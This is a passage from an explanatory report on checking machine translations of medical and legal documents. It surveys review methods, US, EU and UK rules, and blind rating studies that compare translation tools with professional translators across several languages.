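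A bilingual expert who reads both the source and the translation avoids many of these problems. The ideal reviewer of a discharge sheet would be the doctor who wrote it, if that doctor also read the patient's language well, though such a doctor would have less need for machine translation.

### Back-translation and reconciliation

The most elaborate form of back-translation comes from clinical trials, where researchers can pool results across languages only if every patient answers the same questions. In 2005 a task force of ISPOR, a society for research on health outcomes, set out a procedure that many trials follow. Two translators independently translate the questionnaire, and the team compares and merges their versions, a step called reconciliation. Another translator, who has not seen the original, translates the merged version back into the source language, and the team investigates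 any differences from the original. Finally, a few patients read the translation and explain in their own words what each question means.

Consent forms for research often get a shorter version of this procedure, with one translation and one back-translation. The ethics committee may also want a signed statement from the translator.

The two independent translations help reveal ambiguity. If the translators interpret a phrase differently, the discrepancy appears at reconciliation, even if neither noticed the ambiguity alone. The back-translation then shows the author any omissions and reversals of meaning. It would have revealed the kidney error immediately, because the doctor who wrote "hold" would have read "keep taking".

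Back-translation can miss some errors because translating the text back reverses them. Suppose a depression questionnaire has the line "I feel blue", and the Spanish version is *Me siento azul*, which gives the colour but not the sadness. A literal back-translation is "I feel blue", which matches the original exactly even though the Spanish has lost its meaning. An over-literal translation can even do better on this test than a natural one, whose back-translation will differ more from the original. A skilled back-translator may also hide mistakes by guessing what a garbled phrase was supposed to mean and writing that. This is a good reason to finish by asking patients about the translation, since they have no English version to help them.

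The full procedure can take weeks, which is reasonable for a questionnaire that thousands of people will answer but too slow for a patient who is going home that afternoon.

### Certified translation for courts

Courts usually want a person to take responsibility for a translation. In the United States and Britain, the translator or the translation company attaches a signed statement that the translation is complete and accurate. In Germany, Spain and many other countries, a court or ministry authorises certain translators, often called sworn translators, who add a stamp and signature. Americans sometimes also have the signed statement notarised, but the notary only confirms who signed it and does not check the translation.

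Certification is a promise about the text but does not in itself add another check. The translator who signs may be the only person who has compared the translation with the original, and may have started from machine output. Still, signing probably makes translators more careful, particularly about omissions, since certifying an incomplete translation as complete is a false statement. Certified translators also tend to account for everything on the page, including stamps and illegible handwriting. If a phrase in a letter is ambiguous, they can say so in a note and leave the court to decide what it means.

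A certified translation can still get the law or the medicine wrong, and it preserves the author's mistakes, as a translation of evidence should. Litigation offers an extra safeguard because the other side can hire its own translator, who has a strong incentive to find errors. This works only if the original is in the file and the other side can afford the translator.

### Lists, automatic checks and labels

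Reviewers do better if the hospital or court gives them a glossary, an agreed list of terms and their translations. After one mistranslation of "hold", a hospital could add "hold (a medicine)" with the translation "stop taking for now", and every later translator and post-editor would have it. Someone still has to notice which sense applies, because a nurse may also write "hold the baby upright".

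A do-not-translate list contains the words that should stay as they are. One of Nunziatini and Marg's clients wanted light post-editing of its online support articles, with all product names left in English. The software had translated an unrecognized product name literally into Portuguese, and a light post-editor might well have let this pass. Welocalize gave the post-editors a list of the names and trained them to check for these too. A hospital's list could include its drugs, its clinics and its own name. It would be wise to list each drug's brand and generic names together, since the doctor may write one and the pharmacy may print the other on the bottle.

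Software can compare such a list with the finished translation, and the figures in the source with those in the translation. *Key Definitions*, a glossary from the translation company LinguaLinx, includes numerical consistency among its routine checks. This check would catch 5 mg that had become 50 mg, but not a dose that was wrong in the source or two correct doses attached to the wrong drugs. It may also raise a false alarm when 3 p.m. properly becomes 15:00.

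ASTM International, an American standards body, describes labels for readers of translations in its translation standard, F2575. The 2023 edition used "Bilingually Reviewed Translation" and "Unedited Machine Translation". ASTM's *Revision of F2575-23e2 Standard Practice for Language Translation* proposed replacing these with "Professionally Verified Translation" and "Un-Verified Translation", on the grounds that the old labels no longer served the translation community best. ASTM published a new edition, *Standard Practice for Language Translation* (2025), in November 2025.

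One clear advantage of the proposed wording is that "un-verified" can also describe an unchecked translation by a bilingual receptionist, which "unedited machine translation" cannot. But "professionally verified" is vaguer than "bilingually reviewed", which makes clear that somebody compared the two languages. A doctor who had read only the Spanish might honestly think that "professionally verified" applied. Either warning label is more useful to a court, which can order a better translation, than to a patient at home who has nobody to ask about the instructions.

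### A workflow for hospitals

Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, combine several of these measures in a plan for hospitals that want to use language models. The authors work at Stanford and at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They build on the way many hospital translators already work:

1. A staff member requests a translation in the electronic record system, and a language model immediately produces a draft. The hospital can have the model clean up messy or jargon-filled English first, with a separate "preparation" prompt.
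2. A translator opens the draft in the same system and corrects it, using the translation tools they normally use.
3. If the hospital usually has a second translator check the work, that person checks it now.
4. The first translator finishes the formatting and delivers the text to the patient.

The system keeps a record of each job, including the model's draft, the final version, the translator's identity and the time spent editing. Lopez and colleagues would test the model on old documents first and then run a small trial, perhaps two weeks in one language. They suggest starting with texts that the model handles well, which they say might include routine discharge summaries in Spanish but not Korean consent forms for surgery.

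Lopez and colleagues' most unusual proposal is for the system to occasionally ask translators to justify leaving a sentence unedited, in case they have come to trust the software too much. They compare this to the warnings doctors see when they prescribe two drugs that interact, but doctors override most of those warnings. If a discharge sheet had one bad sentence, a system that asked about one sentence in 20, chosen at random, would have only a 5 per cent chance of picking it. The questions might still make translators read everything more attentively, but Lopez and colleagues report no test of this. It would probably be better to ask about sentences that contain a drug, a number or a "not". The system should also choose sentences from the source text, because otherwise it could not ask about a sentence that is missing from the translation.

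The records could help find careless reviewers. Nunziatini and Marg already measure how many characters post-editors change, and look more closely at a text if the figure is suspiciously low. But a low figure may only mean the draft was good. The measure is also a poor guide to how dangerous an error is, since changing "keep taking" to "stop taking" alters only a few characters.

For a closer look at quality, Lopez and colleagues recommend that translators mark errors with MQM in a sample of texts, perhaps once a month. They suggest using software to pick sentences that differ from one another. This is a good way to discover new kinds of error, but it would distort estimates of how common errors are, because unusual sentences would be over-represented. A hospital that wants to estimate its error rate should also take a random sample.

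They also describe a test with patients. A clinician picks five key points from the English summary and turns them into open questions, which a patient representative answers after reading only the translation. For the kidney instruction, the question might be what to do with the medicine before the appointment, and the answer "keep taking it" would expose the error. This test comes closer than any severity score to measuring what readers would do, although it covers only the five points the clinician chose.

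### One paragraph through every check

Suppose a doctor writes this for a patient who reads Spanish:

> You have a blood clot in your leg. Take Coumadin 5 mg every evening. Do not take ibuprofen for your back pain. You need PT on Monday.

In this invented example, the software produces a fluent Spanish text that means:

> You have a blood clot in your leg. Take coumarin 5 mg every evening. You need physical therapy on Monday.

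The translation has three errors. The doctor used "PT" to mean prothrombin time, a blood test that helps to set the dose of Coumadin, but it can also stand for physical therapy. Coumarin (*cumarina* in Spanish) is a plant compound related to the drug, and the patient's pharmacy will not have it. The warning about ibuprofen is missing, and ibuprofen makes serious bleeding more likely in people who take Coumadin. The table shows what a competent person would probably find at each check if that check were the only one.

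| Check | "PT" | Drug name | Missing sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light post-editing | Probably missed | Could go either way | Found |
| Full post-editing | Could go either way | Found | Found |
| Revision | Could go either way | Found | Found |
| Subject-matter review of the Spanish alone | Could go either way | Found | Probably missed |
| Back-translation, read by the doctor | Found | Could go either way | Found |
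| Certified translation | Noted, if the translator sees the ambiguity | Found | Found |
| Automatic checks | Missed | Found, if the name is on the list | Found, if the software matches sentences |

"PT" is the hardest for translators because the English mentions back pain, which makes physical therapy a sensible guess. A translator with medical experience might remember that people on Coumadin need blood tests, and ask. A Spanish-speaking doctor might wonder why the sheet mentions no test. The author would see the mistake at once in a back-translation, because she knows what she meant. But she might miss the wrong drug name if the back-translator assumed *cumarina* meant Coumadin and wrote "Coumadin".

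A certified translator who spotted the ambiguity could keep "PT" and explain both meanings in a note. That would suit a court reading the sheet as evidence in a negligence case, but the patient would still not know where to go on Monday.

The preparation prompt could make errors harder to catch. If the model wrongly expanded "PT" to "physical therapy" while tidying the English, a translator who saw only the tidied version would find that it matched the Spanish. The translator needs to see the doctor's own words, and the doctor should approve any expanded abbreviation before the software translates it.

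## What laws and official rules require

US health law requires a human to check many machine translations but leaves most details of the check to the hospital. Immigration authorities instead require a translator to sign for the accuracy of the finished text, whatever tools they used. The National Health Service in England advises against machine translation altogether.

### The US health rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health care law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. This includes discrimination based on national origin, which regulators have long taken to cover shutting out people who speak little English. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the detailed regulations, which bind virtually every hospital, clinic, nursing home and health insurer in the country (Youdelman and de Kervor, *What is Required Under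 Title VI and Section 1557*, 2025).

In 2024 HHS added a paragraph on machine translation, numbered 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3). The official online text, eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, lists three situations in which a qualified human translator must review the machine's work:

- The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
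- Accuracy is essential.
- The source text contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Any one of these conditions is enough. "Hold the kidney medicine" meets at least the last two, since a mistake could injure the patient and "hold" is hospital jargon. Accuracy is arguably essential even in a plain reminder to come at eight on Thursday, because a patient who is told the wrong day misses the appointment. Christina Nguyen, a lawyer who advises health companies, concludes in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (2026) that many healthcare documents are likely to meet at least one condition. The clearest exemptions are probably texts such as directions to the car park.

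A qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in written English and at least one other written language. They must be able to translate accurately and impartially, using any necessary specialised vocabulary, "without changes, omissions, or additions", and must follow professional ethics, including confidentiality. The definition includes no requirement for a degree, exam or licence. A bilingual doctor could qualify only after demonstrating these skills.

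The rule does not require subject-matter review, so a translator who approves a faithful translation of a doctor's dosing mistake has met the definition.

The review requirement also applies only when the hospital itself uses the software. If staff hand over an English page and the patient photographs it with a translation app, nobody has to check the result. The hospital must still take "reasonable steps" to give the patient meaningful access, and it must attach a notice to discharge papers explaining that free language help is available. The notice must be in English and at least 15 other languages common in the state. A patient like the man with the cervical collar would learn from the notice that he could ask for help, provided his language was included.

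### The December 2024 letter

The Office for Civil Rights, HHS's enforcement arm, explained its reading of the rule in a letter to health organisations, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024). It warned them not to rely on employees who merely describe themselves as fluent. In an emergency, a paramedic with no other language help may use machine translation while someone finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation "as soon as practicable" afterwards.

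For texts that meet none of the three conditions, the office advised organisations to warn patients that the translation may contain errors. This advice goes further than the regulation. Nguyen points out that HHS chose not to require that every machine translation be reviewed or that patients be told about the software.

The letter is not legally binding, so its warning is only advice. The paragraph on machine translation contains no exception for emergencies, so a hospital that uses the emergency allowance is relying on the office to keep to its stated reading. McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility* took the letter as a sign that HHS meant to enforce the language rules, since it rarely sends such letters, but doubted whether the next administration would share that priority.

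### What the health rule leaves open

Neither the rule nor the letter defines a review. The letter mentions proofreading and ensuring accuracy, which could mean anything from a quick read to full post-editing. The rule does not expressly require the translator to compare the translation with the source, although there would be little reason to require a bilingual reviewer otherwise. A hospital could order light post-editing and argue that it had complied, but it would struggle to defend that choice after a serious error, because a separate paragraph requires language help to be accurate.

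That paragraph also requires the help to be timely, but it sets no deadline, so a hospital could argue that a review lasting several days complies.

The rule requires no signature, log or label. If a patient complains a year later, the hospital may be unable to show that anyone checked the translation. The record system that Lopez and colleagues propose would provide that evidence. It could also help in an investigation, because the regulation requires officials to consider how effective an organisation's written language procedures are.

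The rules don't set a permitted error rate for the software or the reviewer. The review requirement is the same for an old version of Google Translate as for the best language model of 2026, and the same for Spanish as for Somali. Hospitals therefore don't have to prove how accurate their software is, but they also can't reduce their duty to review by choosing a better system.

### The rule's status in late 2026

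The paragraph on machine translation was still in the official text of the 2024 regulations on 20 July 2026, and no later amendment or proposal to amend it has been found. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the regulations, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions remain in force.

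A change in how agencies apply a related law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, could matter more. Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in all federally funded programmes. Agencies long applied it to policies with a discriminatory effect, known as disparate impact, even if nobody intended one, so an English-only service could break the rules. The Justice Department decided to drop disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations (Federal Register, 2025). HHS did the same on 23 July 2026 and will now act only against intentional discrimination under Title VI.

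LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers for older people, notes that the HHS change applies only to Title VI. The translation paragraph remains in place because it is part of the Section 1557 regulations. However, its legal basis looks weaker, because Section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI. A hospital facing a penalty could argue that HHS has no power to demand reviewed translations where nobody meant to discriminate. The Department of Energy has already made a similar argument. It removed some of its own language rules on the grounds that Title VI does not let an agency dictate services in other languages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Language-Access Requirements for Federally Funded Programs and Federal Agencies* (2025). It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument against the health rule.

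The Office for Civil Rights still enforces Section 1557. It judges each case individually, giving most weight to the importance of the programme and of the communication. It usually seeks a voluntary agreement, and its most severe sanction is loss of federal funding. *HHS’ Office for Civil Rights Secures Provider Compliance with Disability Rights Laws* (HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2026) describes two cases that the office resolved in April, and in September the office announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital (HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2026). All three cases concerned deaf patients, so they offer little guidance on how the office would treat an unreviewed machine translation of a discharge sheet.

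Patients can sue under Section 1557 only in some circumstances. Someone injured by a bad translation might do better with an ordinary negligence claim, using the hospital's breach of the rule as evidence of carelessness.

### English as the official language

On 1 March 2025, President Trump signed an order making English the official language of the United States. It revoked an order from 2000 that required federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English proficiency. The new order does not require any agency to change its services, but it did require the Justice Department to withdraw its old guidance, which the department did that April.

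In July 2025 the Justice Department announced it would lead an effort to "minimize non-essential multilingual services" across the government. Where agencies still need translations, it encouraged them to consider "responsible use" of artificial intelligence and machine translation, as Slator's *US DOJ Urges Cuts to ‘Non-Essential Language Services’* reports. In 2011 the department's civil rights staff had strongly discouraged machine translation, even with a disclaimer, and recommended review by a qualified professional. FedScoop's *How to use machine translation responsibly in government*, which draws on a former government AI engineer, objects that the July memo does not explain what responsible use is. The department promised new guidance within 180 days, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*, but had apparently issued none when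 that period ended in January 2026.

The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* stresses that the order and the memo apply to federal agencies and do not change the duties of organisations that receive federal money. A private hospital therefore still needs a reviewer for its discharge sheets, while a federal tax office could send out a machine-translated letter without one. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, also needs a reviewer, because Section 1557 covers health programmes run by the government.

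### Certificates in US immigration cases

US Citizenship and Immigration Services decides applications for residence and citizenship, and some asylum claims. Under 8 CFR 103.2(b)(3), anyone who sends it a foreign-language document must attach a full English translation. The translator must certify that the translation is complete and accurate and that they are competent to translate from that language into English. Immigration courts have a similar rule, 8 CFR 1003.33.

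Neither rule mentions machine translation, professional qualifications or a second reader. A bilingual friend may translate a witness letter, or correct a machine translation of it, and certify the result. The rules still exclude raw machine translation, because software cannot sign the certification and a person who reads no Dari cannot honestly certify that they are competent to translate it.

If the certificate is missing, the agency can ask for it or refuse the application. Knowingly signing a false certificate can be a crime. An honest mistake is much harder to catch, because the certificate looks the same whether or not the translation is accurate.

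The applicant normally has to find and pay the translator. Advancing Justice – AAJC's *AI Translations in Community Advocacy* (2026) reports that many community groups have turned to AI translation as federal funding cuts reduced their language resources. It still recommends certified human translators whenever possible, and warns that AI translation can have especially bad consequences in immigration and criminal matters.

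### Guidance for US courts

State courts also translate their own forms, notices and web pages. In *Machine Translation*, a guide from the National Center for State Courts, Spulak (2025) advises courts never to use machine translation for court events, for legal or procedural information, or for long and complex exchanges. Spulak says they may use it for brief, simple conversations outside the courtroom, and for drafts that a professional translator then reviews. Spulak also recommends telling users when a machine produced a translation and giving them a way to complain.

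One of Spulak's examples is a wrong hearing date. Someone who misses the hearing because of it could lose the case by default or be arrested. The sentence that gives the date is short and plain, and software will usually translate it correctly, so a court that chose which texts to review by difficulty alone would probably leave it unchecked.

The guide is advisory, so courts don't have to follow it. Spulak acknowledges that there is little research on legal translation, and takes some of the evidence from Taira and colleagues' study of discharge instructions. The guide also dates from mid-2025, and language models have improved a lot since then. Spulak advises courts to reassess the software regularly, which seems wiser than treating the guide's conclusions as permanent.

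### European Union and United Kingdom rules

EU Directive 2010/64 gives suspects and defendants in criminal proceedings the right to receive written translations, within a reasonable time, of all documents essential to their defence. These always include detention decisions, charges and judgments. The state pays, even if the defendant is convicted. Denmark is the only member state outside the directive.

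The directive requires translations to be good enough for defendants to know the case against them and defend themselves, but it does not mention machine translation. Member states must take concrete measures to ensure this quality and must try to set up registers of qualified translators. Defendants must be able to complain that a translation is inadequate, though a defence lawyer who reads both languages is more likely to notice a problem.

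Authorities may sometimes give an oral translation or summary instead of a written one, provided the proceedings remain fair. They must record that they did so, but the directive doesn't require them to record who checked a written translation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds little to these rules. Its preamble lists translating initial documents as an example of a preparatory task, and a system used for such a task can fall outside the Act's strictly regulated "high-risk" category.

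In England, 2018 NHS guidance on translation in primary care advises against automated online services such as Google Translate because nobody can assure their quality. This is simpler than the American rule because staff do not have to decide whether a text is technical or critical. But if staff use machine translation anyway, the guidance does not help them decide which translations most need checking. The guidance has no penalty of its own, so a patient harmed by a mistranslation would have to complain or sue for negligence.

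The UK's immigration tribunal requires an English translation of any foreign-language document, though in Wales some documents may be in Welsh. The Home Office, which decides most immigration applications before they reach the tribunal, asks for a dated translation with the translator's name, signature, contact details and confirmation of accuracy. The American certificate doesn't require contact details, which are useful because an official with doubts can call the translator. Under separate guidance on AI, judges in England and Wales, including tribunal judges, should check the accuracy of AI output before relying on it and keep private information out of public chatbots. A judge who reads only English needs a translator to check a machine translation.

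### The rules compared

| Rule | Which texts | Which reviewer | Proof of review | Result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health rule | Machine translations that meet any of three conditions | Qualified human translator | None specified | Investigation and, at worst, loss of federal funding |
| US immigration applications | All foreign-language documents | None beyond the translator, who certifies their own competence | Translator's certificate | Request for the certificate, or refusal |
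| US state court guide | Machine-translated drafts of court documents | Professional translator | None specified | None, as it is only advice |
| EU directive | Documents essential to a criminal defence | Left to each country | None for written translations | Complaint or legal challenge |
| NHS guidance in England | Information for patients | Professional translator in place of software | None specified | No automatic penalty |
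| UK Home Office applications | Documents not in English or Welsh | None beyond the translator | Signed, dated statement with contact details | The Home Office may disregard the document |

Of the six rules, only the US health rule requires human review of machine translation, and a hospital can comply without keeping evidence of the review. The immigration authorities ask for evidence, but it comes from the person who made the translation. None of the six rules requires a second translator or a subject expert.

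### The dispute over mandatory review

The case for compulsory review is that patients cannot check the translation themselves, and a warning that the page may contain errors does not show where they are. Skipping review saves the hospital money, but the patient bears most of the harm, so without a rule busy hospitals would be tempted to skip it. A rule also gives hospitals a reason to hire more translators, which could ease the present shortage.

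Khoong makes the opposing case in the UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*. Fewer than 30 per cent of outpatient settings have professional translations of care plans available, so she argues for comparing the risk of machine errors with the risk of providing the text only in English. She expects that, for low-risk messages, refusing to use machine translation will increasingly do more harm than using it. She recommends considering it only for low-risk texts from English into Spanish, and does not propose dropping human translators.

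Hospitals must take reasonable steps to be understood, so the law does not openly allow them to leave patients with only an English page. But "reasonable steps" is vague and the review requirement is specific, so a cautious hospital lawyer might prefer an English page with a notice about free language help to an unreviewed Spanish page, even if the Spanish page would be better for the patient.

A simple calculation shows what the dispute turns on. Suppose that under a mandatory rule *r* patients in every 100 get a reviewed translation, and the others get only English. Without the rule, all 100 get an unreviewed machine translation. Let *E* be the average harm from an English-only page and *M* the average harm from an unreviewed translation. If reviewed translations do no harm, the rule is better when

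(100 − r) × E < 100 × M, which means r > 100 × (1 − M/E)

If an unreviewed translation does a tenth as much harm as an English page, a rule requiring human review is better only if more than 90 patients in 100 get a reviewed translation. If it does 60 per cent as much harm, the threshold falls to 40. These ratios are invented, but the real ratio is probably lower for Spanish than for languages that the software translates badly. At the New England hospital where only eight patients in 100 got instructions in their own language, the rule would be better only if it brought in many more translators or if unreviewed translations were nearly as harmful as English pages.

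The threshold also depends on what the patient gets along with the English page. If the patient also gets the interpreted conversation that Taira and colleagues recommend, *E* falls and the case for mandatory review becomes stronger. Khoong's argument is strongest when the patient would get only the page.

Regulators could keep the requirement but allow more time for some texts. HHS already accepts later review in emergencies, and could extend this to discharge sheets when no translator is available. The patient would leave with a machine translation marked as unchecked, a translator would review it by the next day, and a nurse would phone the patient with an interpreter to explain any correction. In the kidney case, the patient might take the drug for one more day rather than until the appointment. Later review would not work for consent to surgery, because the surgeon might already have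 operated by the next day.

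## Blind ratings of translated medical texts

Whether mandatory review helps patients depends partly on how much harm unreviewed translations do. Most of the evidence comes from bilingual raters, who judge the accuracy and likely harm of translations without knowing who or what produced them.

### How a blind rating works

Researchers usually take discharge instructions from a hospital's files and remove anything that could identify the patient. Software and a professional translator then each translate the same English text. A rater sees the English next to one of the translations, with nothing to show which of the two produced it, and scores the translation from 1 to 5 on several scales. Most studies use the same four: fluency, adequacy (how much of the information survives), meaning (whether the sense and connotations survive) and severity (how much harm the errors could do). On every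 scale, 5 is the best score.

Researchers hide the source of each translation because many raters are professional translators, who might look harder for mistakes in text they knew came from a machine and have some interest in the machine doing badly. Raters can sometimes guess the source anyway. Martos and colleagues warn that differences in fluency may have revealed it in their study at Seattle Children's Hospital. When researchers asked raters to guess the source for *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), the raters often mistook machine translations for professional ones.

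Researchers usually test for non-inferiority. They decide in advance how much worse the machine's average score may be before the difference matters, then calculate a range of plausible values for the true difference. The machine passes only if the whole range lies within the limit. Martos and colleagues set the limit at 0.2 points, while the 2026 emergency department study allowed 0.5, which made its test much easier to pass.

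### Early tests of Google Translate

Raters in the early studies judged only Google's output, with no professional translations for comparison. In *Use of the Updated Google Translate Algorithm*, an abstract of their 2019 study, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues explain that nobody had assessed the software for medical use since Google changed its algorithm.

In 2019 and early 2020, Taira and colleagues gave Google's translations of 20 common instructions to 20 bilingual volunteers from outside health care, who explained in English what each one meant. Based on these explanations, the translations kept the meaning 94 per cent of the time in Spanish, 90 per cent in Tagalog, 82.5 per cent in Korean, 82 per cent in Chinese, 77.5 per cent in Vietnamese, 67.5 per cent in Farsi and 55 per cent in Armenian. Only two people judged the Armenian, so the true figure could plausibly be between 38 and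 71 per cent. The volunteer given the first Farsi worksheet could not read it because the text ran from left to right, the wrong direction for Farsi, but a doctor who knew no Farsi would probably have handed it to a patient.

The volunteers' figures for Spanish and Chinese are very close to the 92 and 81 per cent from Khoong's professional translators. Taira and colleagues treat this as useful evidence that ordinary readers and professionals judge translations alike, but it is fairly weak because the two groups read different sentences. The volunteers had also lived in the United States for 23 years on average, and new arrivals might have understood less.

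### The Seattle comparison

Martos and colleagues used 34 sets of discharge instructions that the hospital had issued between May 2023 and May 2024. They ranged from 76 to 1,177 words, and doctors had built most of them from templates. An outside company's translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated all 34 into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. The researchers divided the texts into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words for scoring.

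Two professional translators scored the texts in each language. They practised together on six sets of instructions, then each scored about half the sections alone. The same person always scored both the machine and professional versions of a text, but not consecutively. A strict rater would therefore have been strict with both versions. Comparisons within a language are much more reliable than comparisons between languages, which had different raters.

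Scores from 1 (harms the patient) to 3 (delays care) counted as clinically impactful. "Changes in poetry" scored 2. One translation of an asthma plan scored 1 because it kept the opening of the "yellow zone", for when a child feels unwell, but left out the instruction to take rescue medicine. In a list of reasons to call the heart doctor, "limping" became unintelligible, which scored 3. A translation that dropped "on-call" from "Orthopedic Resident on-call" scored 5 because the phone number remained.

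In Spanish, raters found clinically impactful errors in 7 per cent of the machine's sections and 7 per cent of the professionals'. The machine did far worse in the other languages:

- In Chinese, the figures were 52 per cent for the machine and 20 per cent for professionals.
- In Vietnamese, they were 41 and 14 per cent.
- In Somali, they were 92 and 13 per cent.

The average Spanish severity scores were almost identical, at 4.66 for the machine and 4.69 for professionals. Raters found the machine's Spanish less fluent, scoring it 3.82 on average against 4.20 for professionals. The machine narrowly failed the non-inferiority test for meaning, because the plausible range for the difference just touched the 0.2 limit. The Spanish result is encouraging for hospitals, but it applies only to this language and this software. The machine's Somali translations were unusable for patients, since a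 reader would meet a potentially harmful error in nearly every paragraph.

### From sections to whole documents

A patient goes home with a whole document, and a 7 per cent error rate per section sounds better than it is. The 34 documents had an average of 148 ÷ 34 = 4.35 sections. If errors fall independently, the chance that a document has at least one section with an error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where *p* is the rate per section and *n* is the number of sections. For Spanish this gives 1 − 0.93^4.35, or about 27 per cent. The table compares this prediction with what the raters found.

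| Translation | Sections with a clinically impactful error | Documents, predicted | Documents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, machine | 7% | 27% | 23.5% |
| Spanish, professional | 7% | 27% | 11.8% |
| Chinese, machine | 52% | 96% | 88.2% |
| Chinese, professional | 20% | 62% | 58.8% |
| Vietnamese, machine | 41% | 90% | 82.4% |
| Vietnamese, professional | 14% | 48% | 38.2% |
| Somali, machine | 92% | Over 99% | 97.1% |
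| Somali, professional | 13% | 45% | 32.4% |

The observed share of documents with an error is always lower than predicted, partly because the documents differ in length. At an error rate of 7 per cent per section, two documents with five sections each would both have a 30 per cent chance of containing an error. If one has a single section and the other has nine, the average chance falls to 27 per cent, because a long document with several errors still counts only once.

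The machine and the professionals translated the same 34 texts, so length cannot explain the gap between the two Spanish rows. Each made clinically impactful errors in ten sections. The machine's were spread over eight documents, close to the nine the formula predicts, while the professionals' were in only four. Human errors may cluster because a translator who misunderstands a term repeats the mistake throughout a text, or because one translator was careless or tired. Machines can repeat mistakes too, but the machine's Spanish errors looked more like isolated slips. With numbers this small, the difference between eight documents and four could be chance (P = .22).

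If the difference is real, machine translation would expose twice as many patients to an error, but each of the professionals' four bad documents would contain more errors, so the total harm might be similar. Scattered errors are probably harder for a reviewer to catch. Someone who finds one mistake in a document will read the rest more carefully, but most of the machine's bad documents contained only one.

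### Errors by professional translators

In the Seattle study, raters found clinically impactful errors in 20 of the 34 professionally translated Chinese documents, 13 of the Vietnamese ones and 11 of the Somali ones. Martos and colleagues used a commercial company because hospitals normally get translations this way, so real patients may be receiving documents with similar errors.

Some of these errors may reflect the rater's judgment more than the quality of the translation, because only one translator scored each section and translators can disagree about whether a phrase would delay care. But the same raters found far fewer errors in the professional translations than in the machine translations, so they were not marking everything as wrong.

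Other ratings also show that professional work is an imperfect standard. *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish* (Ray, Kats and colleagues, 2025) compared professional translations of 20 sets of paediatric patient instructions with GPT-4o translations from August 2024. Three professional translators marked the errors using MQM, which scores each translation out of 100. The average scores differed by 1.6 points, well within the researchers' preset limit of 5. GPT-4o made fewer mistranslations than the human translators, and raters preferred its version 52 per cent of the time.

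A hospital should compare machine translation with professional translation, not with a perfect text. By that standard, machine translation looks reasonable in Spanish but is still far worse than professional translation in Somali, where the Seattle raters found about seven times as many bad sections in the machine translations as in the professional ones.

The professionals' errors are also relevant to human review, which the US health rule requires for many such texts. Someone who makes mistakes when translating will presumably miss some when checking. But checking is a different task, and a translator may well notice an error in a machine's draft that they could have made themselves.

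### Names and abbreviations in the Massachusetts study

An average score can hide errors in names, as the automatic scores can. Wu and colleagues therefore had their raters score proper nouns and abbreviations separately, from 0 (dangerous) to 2 (accurate). The raters gave the same kind of score to explanations of the diagnosis, follow-up instructions, medication instructions and warnings about when to return.

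A team at a hospital in Massachusetts wrote four short sets of instructions based on real ones. In September 2024 they translated these into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese with ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. One hospital translator per language rated the translations without knowing which tool had made them. The study had no professional translations for comparison.

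Abbreviations caused more danger than names. The raters gave the worst scores to abbreviations and to explanations of the diagnosis or test results. Google left "PCP" (primary care physician) in English in its Portuguese and Albanian translations, and the other tools' translations did not make clear which doctor to call. Copilot left the abbreviated name of a condition in English, although Brazilians don't use abbreviations for medical conditions. Google used the Portuguese abbreviation, which was no better because patients would not recognise it. ChatGPT-4 added an explanation of what the letters meant, which is probably the right approach for any patient.

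Ordinary words went wrong too. In the instructions for a pregnant woman with bleeding, Google translated "dates" into Albanian as "appointments".

ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79 overall, Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. These scores are too close to rank the three tools with confidence. The clearest difference was in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 scored 3.75 and Google Translate 3.19.

The count of harmful errors is too unclear to calculate a reliable error rate. Wu and colleagues write that Copilot and Google Translate "produced a total of five potentially harmful translation errors", which could mean five each or five between them. Their results by language list two Albanian documents and one Portuguese document with harmful errors for each tool, or six in total. Five errors each is possible if some documents had harmful errors in more than one category.

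ChatGPT-4 made errors, but the raters considered none of them harmful. In Albanian, it gave an inaccurate diagnosis in two of the four documents and left the word "fetal" out of "fetal heart rate". A pregnant patient could think the phrase referred to her own heart, and another rater might have considered that error harmful.

Zero is also a less impressive result in a small sample. If a system makes no harmful errors in *n* independent documents, the highest true rate that is still reasonably plausible (the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent range) is

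1 − 0.05^(1/n)

ChatGPT-4 produced only 12 documents, so its true rate could be as high as 22 per cent. Even that limit is a little too low, because the 12 documents came from only four English texts.

### Differences between languages

Kong and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate in Spanish, Chinese and Russian. Khoong's poster, *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate*, appears to describe the same project. It describes a sample of 50 real sets of emergency department instructions and expected the analysis to be complete by summer 2024. In Chinese, ChatGPT's sentences were 94.6 per cent accurate and Google's 89.5 per cent. In Russian, the figures were about 89 and 80 per cent, according to *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026).

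Kokorelias and colleagues attribute the weaker Russian to doctors' complicated sentences. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Spanish and Chinese translations started from the same English sentences. Perhaps complicated English is harder to translate into Russian, whose word endings have to show how the parts of a sentence relate to each other.

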